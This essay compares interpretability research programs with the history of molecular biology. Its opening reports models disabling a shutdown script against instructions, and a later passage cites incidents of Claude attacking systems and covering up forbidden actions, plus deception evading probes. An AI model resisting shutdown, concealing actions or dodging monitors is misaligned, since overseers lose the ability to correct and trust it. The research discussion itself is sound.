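In another case the team studied a model's behaviour and written reasoning without looking inside the network. Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving maths problems on a computer when it received a message that the computer would shut down before it had finished. The model sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when the instructions asked it to allow the shutdown, which looked like resistance to human control. After reading its reasoning, the researchers concluded that it was confused, because it could not both finish the problems and let the computer shut down. When they added that the shutdown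 took priority over everything else, the model always complied. Another group later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted even with the clearer instruction, so confusion may not explain every case.

The program lets researchers follow their curiosity, within limits. They start in a setting that resembles future systems in some important way, such as the transcripts of Gemini 3's training, and explore whatever looks interesting. After about two weeks, they look for an objective task that would show whether they have found something true and useful. If they cannot find one, they try another approach or problem.

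The podcast host Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda in July 2025, described Nanda's change of mind as a move from a "low chance of incredibly big deal" to a "high chance of medium big deal". Neither is obviously the better bet, because nobody knows the real probabilities or payoffs. For example, a 2 per cent chance of something worth 100 has the same average value as a 50 per cent chance of something worth 4.

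### The case for full understanding

In December 2025 Leo Gao, who worked on OpenAI's weight-sparse transformers, defended the older goal in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, speaking only for himself. He compared interpretability to a debugger, which shows a program's state as it runs. A programmer who looks for a fault by printing a few values learns a little from each run, but with a debugger may discover at once that several assumptions were wrong. Gao thinks that people who try to tell from behaviour alone whether a model is scheming are working without a debugger. He also expects future AI to differ greatly from today's models. A safety method that people understand is more likely to keep working on those models, or at least to give some warning before it fails.

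Gao argued that the ambitious program does have ways to measure progress. Researchers can replace a feature's real activations with ones predicted from a written explanation and see whether the model still performs well. They can also use causal scrubbing, which takes activations that should not matter if the explanation is right and replaces them with activations from other inputs. On the strictest measures Gao could think of, every existing method scores zero, so researchers use weaker measures and gradually tighten them. This creates a bad incentive, because a circuit that passes a stricter test looks no more impressive than an older one that passed an easier test.

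As evidence of progress, Gao compared his team's circuits with the GPT-2 circuit for indirect objects. The GPT-2 circuit has 26 attention heads with 64 channels each, while his team's circuits for tasks of roughly similar difficulty need about half a dozen channels and neurons. His team's test was also stricter. The GPT-2 researchers replaced everything outside their circuit with averages over similar sentences, which still contain the information that a name comes next, while Gao's team removed that information by using averages over all kinds of text. But his models were built to be easy to understand, and he acknowledges that neurons picked at random from them are much harder to understand than those in the published circuits.

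One reply argued that full understanding is impossible. To be certain of any answer about a model, a person would have to understand the whole model, since any part left out might overturn the answer. This seems right, but biologists have managed without such certainty. In 2016 researchers at the J. Craig Venter Institute reported a bacterium with only 473 genes, and they did not know what 149 of them did. Potts says AI researchers should be as ambitious as biologists, but the biologists of the 1950s were ambitious about a few processes that occur in every cell and did not try to explain a whole bacterium.

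Another reply pointed to a weakness in pragmatic methods. If developers penalise a model whenever a probe detects deception, training may teach the model to deceive in ways the probe misses. Someone who understood the cause of the deception might be able to remove it instead. This is a good reason to want deeper explanations, but the reply gave no evidence that they would remain more reliable under the same training.

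Both programs gained support in late 2026. In October Cammarata argued that if neurons are mostly understandable, researchers can stop training a second network to untangle the first and return to studying neurons and circuits directly through many quick experiments. According to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*, OpenAI discussed buying or partnering with Goodfire, and OpenAI's chief executive was particularly interested in Cammarata's work.

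Anthropic's team, by contrast, now gives more weight to research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, while keeping some basic research on how models think and generalise. Lindsey (2026) explained the change on 3 December in *Interpretability team priorities update*. Newer models can solve harder problems without writing out their reasoning, so people who monitor only the text will miss more. Anthropic also needs to find out what led Claude to act in real incidents where it attacked computer systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions. These are mostly reasons why safety work has become more urgent, whereas Nanda's team also cited disappointing results. A researcher could accept everything Lindsey wrote and still believe that full reverse-engineering would succeed, given enough time.

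### Discoveries that nobody planned

A critic of the DeepMind program objected that people seldom make great discoveries by asking which work will have the most impact. Newton could hardly have predicted how mechanics would change the world. Zamecnik's career supports this objection. He set out to study cancer, but his most important result was about how all cells make protein. The practical benefits of molecular biology also came late. Human insulin made by bacteria went on sale in 1982, 16 years after biologists finished deciphering the genetic code. A funder who wanted benefits within 18 months would have had no reason to pay for Monod's work on bacteria and sugars.

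Most of the molecular biologists had definite scientific goals, if not practical ones, and weren't simply following their curiosity. Watson and Crick wanted to find the structure of the gene, and Nirenberg wanted to know whether RNA acts as a template. The DeepMind program allows proxy tasks as tests of understanding, so it differs from the biologists' work mainly in asking for a link to safety at the start.

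Nanda's team accepts that some researchers should do basic science with no such link, but thinks too many already do because they enjoy it. The team also thinks the hard part is knowing which ideas deserve persistence. Whether a two-week check helps depends on how much the good ideas that take longer to show promise are worth. Suppose that 10 of every 100 ideas are good, that half of the good ones and a tenth of the bad ones look promising within two weeks, and that a full project takes 26 weeks.

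- Without checks, 100 projects take 2,600 weeks and produce ten successes, or one every 260 weeks.
- With checks, the first two weeks of each take 200 weeks. Five good ideas and nine bad ones survive, and finishing them takes 14 × 24 = 336 weeks. That makes five successes in 536 weeks, or one every 107 weeks.

The checks more than double the rate of success, although they discard half of the good ideas. The advantage disappears if those slower ideas are worth nearly four times as much as the quick ones, and the critic in effect argues that they are worth far more than that. The right interval also depends on the speed of experiments. Two weeks is a long time for someone who can run hundreds of tests a day, but Zamecnik's group needed three years to confirm that its extract was making protein.

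Proxy tasks are subject to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure becomes less reliable when people try hard to improve it. The DeepMind team gives the example of a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions such as "I should lie now". It could score perfectly on a test and still miss real deception. Even when nobody games the proxy, high scores tend to overstate real quality. If real quality and quirks of the test contribute equally to the variation in scores, and both are normally distributed, a method that scores 10 points above average is on average only 5 points better in real quality.

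The team advises researchers to keep asking how a proxy could diverge from the goal, but it has no general way to tell when one has. The coding theorists had the same problem when they judged proposed codes by whether they produced the number 20. Biologists often dealt with this problem by using a second method with different weaknesses, as when Khorana's repeating RNAs confirmed codons that Nirenberg had identified in binding experiments. Interpretability researchers could similarly set aside one task that they never use to develop their methods.

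### How long the discoveries took

The seven discoveries took from two years to twenty.

| Discovery | Starting point | Main result | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double helix | Watson meets Crick, 1951 | structure of DNA, 1953 | 2 |
| Messenger RNA | Volkin and Astrachan's unexplained RNA, 1956 | test with heavy ribosomes, published 1961 | 5 |
| Phage genetics | Delbrück comes to Caltech, 1937 | fluctuation test, 1943 | 6 |
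| Reading the code | Nirenberg plans his experiment, 1959 | nearly all codons known, 1966 | 7 |
| Coding problem | Gamow's proposal, 1953 | first codon and triplet reading, 1961 | 8 |
| Transfer RNA | Zamecnik starts on protein synthesis, 1945 | amino acids found on soluble RNA, 1956 | 11 |
| Lac operon | Monod grows bacteria on two sugars, 1940 | the operon, 1960 | 20 |

The starting points are debatable because Watson and Crick, for example, relied on years of work by other people. But four of the seven discoveries took seven years or more, and several depended on other discoveries on the list.

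Many interpretability researchers think they have less time than that. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, published in April 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, bet that interpretability would be able to diagnose most problems in a model within five to ten years. He also warned that there might not be that much time, since AI systems comparable to a country of geniuses could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027. In September 2026, Benton wrote in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* that AI agents smarter than any living person might exist within a couple of years. One supporter of the ambitious program considered a line of research promising if it could lead somewhere after ten years of effort, perhaps with a lot of help from AI.

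At the biologists' pace, five of the seven discoveries would fit into ten years, but only the double helix into two. Experiments on networks are much faster, which helps less than one might expect, because

total time = time spent on ideas + time spent on experiments / speed-up.

If Monod spent half of his 20 years on experiments, running them 100 times faster would have reduced the total to about ten years. He would have spent the remaining time working from wrong assumptions, such as his long-held belief in a structural link between inducer and enzyme. Similarly, by 1958 biologists had everything they needed to test the idea that ribosomes contain the template for proteins, but they took two more years to think of doing it. Short timelines therefore favour the pragmatic program, unless AI can help researchers come up with ideas faster as well as run experiments faster.

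### Laboratories that could wait

In 1947 the Medical Research Council (MRC), a British public body, set up a small unit in Cambridge for Max Perutz and John Kendrew. Perutz had been working on the structure of haemoglobin since 1937 and published a first rough version in 1960. Few funders would have waited so long. The unit also employed Crick, who was 35 and had no doctorate when he met Watson.

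The unit's managers were not always patient. After Watson and Crick's DNA model failed in 1951, Lawrence Bragg, who ran the physics laboratory that housed the unit, told them to leave DNA to King's College. His decision was reasonable, because the structure they had proposed was impossible. The ban did limited harm because it only stopped them from building models. They kept talking about DNA, and in 1952 they met Chargaff and learned about his ratios. Bragg let them start building again early in 1953, once Pauling had become a rival.

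Perutz later said that laboratories often fail because their scientists never talk to each other. When the unit moved into its own building in 1962, he made sure it had a canteen and had the scientists share their instruments. Biologists had already made most of the seven discoveries by then, so the canteen cannot explain those. But the unit's scientists were in the habit of talking to each other before the move. Crick and Brenner shared an office, and the idea of messenger RNA came out of a conversation in Brenner's college room.

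The Pasteur Institute in Paris was a private foundation and had little money after the war. Monod and Jacob both began there in André Lwoff's crowded attic laboratory, and American funders and the French atomic energy commission later helped pay for their work. Pardee, visiting from California, did the mating experiments with them, and Szilard, another visitor, suggested the double inhibition that Monod had not taken seriously.

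The National Institutes of Health (NIH) paid its own scientists from a budget that Congress was increasing rapidly, so Nirenberg could go two years without publishing. Specialists there also put aside their own work to make RNA for him. Young doctors could do their military service as NIH researchers, which gave its laboratories able assistants.

In all three places, funders who were willing to wait for results paid for slow checking, and researchers talked with each other and combined facts that no one person knew. It is hard to say how much either contributed, because historians rarely study laboratories that had both but discovered nothing. The three places also differed a good deal. Nirenberg worked with a single partner in a small part of a huge institution, while the Paris group depended on regular visitors.

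Company teams have advantages that none of these laboratories had, including enormous computing power and access to the most capable models. But outsiders cannot repeat an experiment on a model whose weights are secret, whereas any phage researcher could get the seven T strains. A company can also change its plans quickly, although Nanda's team says Google gives it a lot of autonomy and that the team did not change direction to prove itself useful. One reader of Gao's essay was glad that OpenAI and DeepMind were trying different approaches, as long as both kept publishing. If OpenAI bought Goodfire, two of the main groups pursuing the ambitious program would have the same management.

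### Research taste

Scientists often say that taste matters most, meaning judgement about which problems, systems and methods are worth the time. Crick gave an unusually practical account of it in his memoir. After the war he was about 30, with a physics degree and several years of work on naval mines, and he had to choose a field. He noticed himself telling some naval officers about recent work on antibiotics, which he knew very little about, and realised that he was gossiping. From this he drew the "gossip test", which says that people are really interested in whatever they gossip about. When he applied it to his recent conversations, he found two subjects, the borderline between living and non-living things and the workings of the brain.

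Crick followed the gossip test twice. The first subject led him to the double helix. In the 1970s he moved to the Salk Institute in California and took up the second, the brain, which he worked on until his death in 2004 without finding anything comparable. The test can identify a problem that someone will keep thinking about without encouragement, which is valuable for work that takes years, but it can't show whether anyone is able to solve the problem yet.

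Brenner put more emphasis on the choice of system. In 1963 he told Perutz that the classical problems of molecular biology were solved or soon would be, and that he wanted to move on to development and the nervous system. He looked for an animal that bred quickly, could be kept in large numbers, and had few enough cells to study every one. He chose *Caenorhabditis elegans*, a worm about a millimetre long with 302 nerve cells. His first major paper on its genetics appeared in 1974, and the wiring diagram of its nervous system followed in 1986. The diagram did not by itself explain how the worm behaves. Brenner and two colleagues won a Nobel Prize in 2002 for work on the worm's organ development and programmed cell death.

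Nanda's team leaves toy models and GPT-2 small off its list of good settings because their quirks may not carry over to the most advanced models. Brenner would probably have started with the toy models. Explaining a process completely requires a system small enough to analyze in full, but researchers who need to know how next year's models will behave should study the most similar models available.

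Nanda has mentored about 50 junior researchers, and he treats taste as a skill that people learn from feedback. He suggests that beginners guess what an experienced mentor will say about a project before asking. He recommends choosing a tentative proxy task, exploring for a few days and then reconsidering the task. He advises people who have explored several times without confirming anything interesting to switch to a project with a fixed goal, where they will learn skills they can use when they explore again. He also encourages people to write publicly and contact researchers whose work they admire, which makes lucky opportunities more likely.

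Parts of this are easy to teach, such as trying a simple method first or writing down a prediction. Judging whether someone has good taste is much harder. Suppose 30 per cent of one researcher's projects succeed and 15 per cent of another's. With n projects each, the standard error of the difference between their success rates is

√((0.3 × 0.7 + 0.15 × 0.85) / n).

The expected difference, 0.15, is twice this error only when n is about 60. People who finish a project every two weeks would need a little over two years to finish 60, while people whose projects take two years would need 120 years. This method can therefore show who is good at choosing short projects, but not who is good at choosing long ones like Perutz's.

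### Experiments run by AI

Until recently, a researcher with a hundred ideas had to choose among them, because each took hours or days to test. AI agents can now test many of them. Cammarata recommends running experiments on neurons "at agentic scale", and AI agents have written texts used to test descriptions of neurons in a Qwen model. Nanda's team found that very simple agents can reliably find interesting differences in how two models behave.

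Some agents also design the experiments. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026), a researcher gives an agent a task and a circuit, and the agent studies the circuit's parts one at a time, choosing experiments and revising its hypotheses. Its explanations seemed to agree with those published by human experts, but this agreement hid serious problems in the evaluation. For example, an agent may have read about a famous circuit during its training, and the human explanation may be incomplete. As a first step, *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* proposes a measure that does not rely on comparison with a human explanation. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) also addresses the task of explaining circuits.

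Cheap experiments make broad search more attractive only if checking the results is also cheap. Suppose a careful researcher spends $1,000 worth of time on each hypothesis and is right one time in five, while an agent tries hypotheses almost at random and is right one time in a thousand.

| Cost of finding one real effect | Careful thought | Broad search |
|---|---|---|
| Experiments cost $100 each | $5,500 | $100,000 |
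| Experiments cost $1 each | about $5,000 | $1,000 |
| The same, with 1 per cent false alarms and $500 to check each positive result | about $5,500 | about $6,500 |

In the last row, the search produces about ten false alarms for each real effect, and checking them takes so much work that careful thought again requires less effort than searching. AI can also do some of the thinking and checking, which would lower every figure in the table and leave the most work in whichever step people still did not trust AI to do.

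Statistics can remove many of the false alarms. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026) cites a standard method for this, which ranks the results of m tests from the least to the most likely to have arisen by chance. To keep the expected share of false findings below 5 per cent, a researcher finds the largest k for which the result in place k has a p-value (the probability of a result at least that extreme if there were no effect) of at most

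0.05 × k / m,

and accepts the first k results. With 10,000 tests and 20 accepted findings, each needs a p-value of 0.0001 or less. This protects against chance, but not against a flaw in the experiment that affects every test in the same way, such as the acid that made Nirenberg and Matthaei miss the protein made from poly-A.

Broad search also works only when there are few enough candidates to test. Matthaei needed only 20 tubes to find the amino acid that poly-U encodes, and an agent could do that kind of work very well. But there are 20⁶⁴, or about 10⁸³, ways to assign 64 triplets to 20 amino acids, which is too many for any number of agents to test. Brenner ruled out a whole class of codes, the fully overlapping ones, by counting the neighbours of each amino acid.
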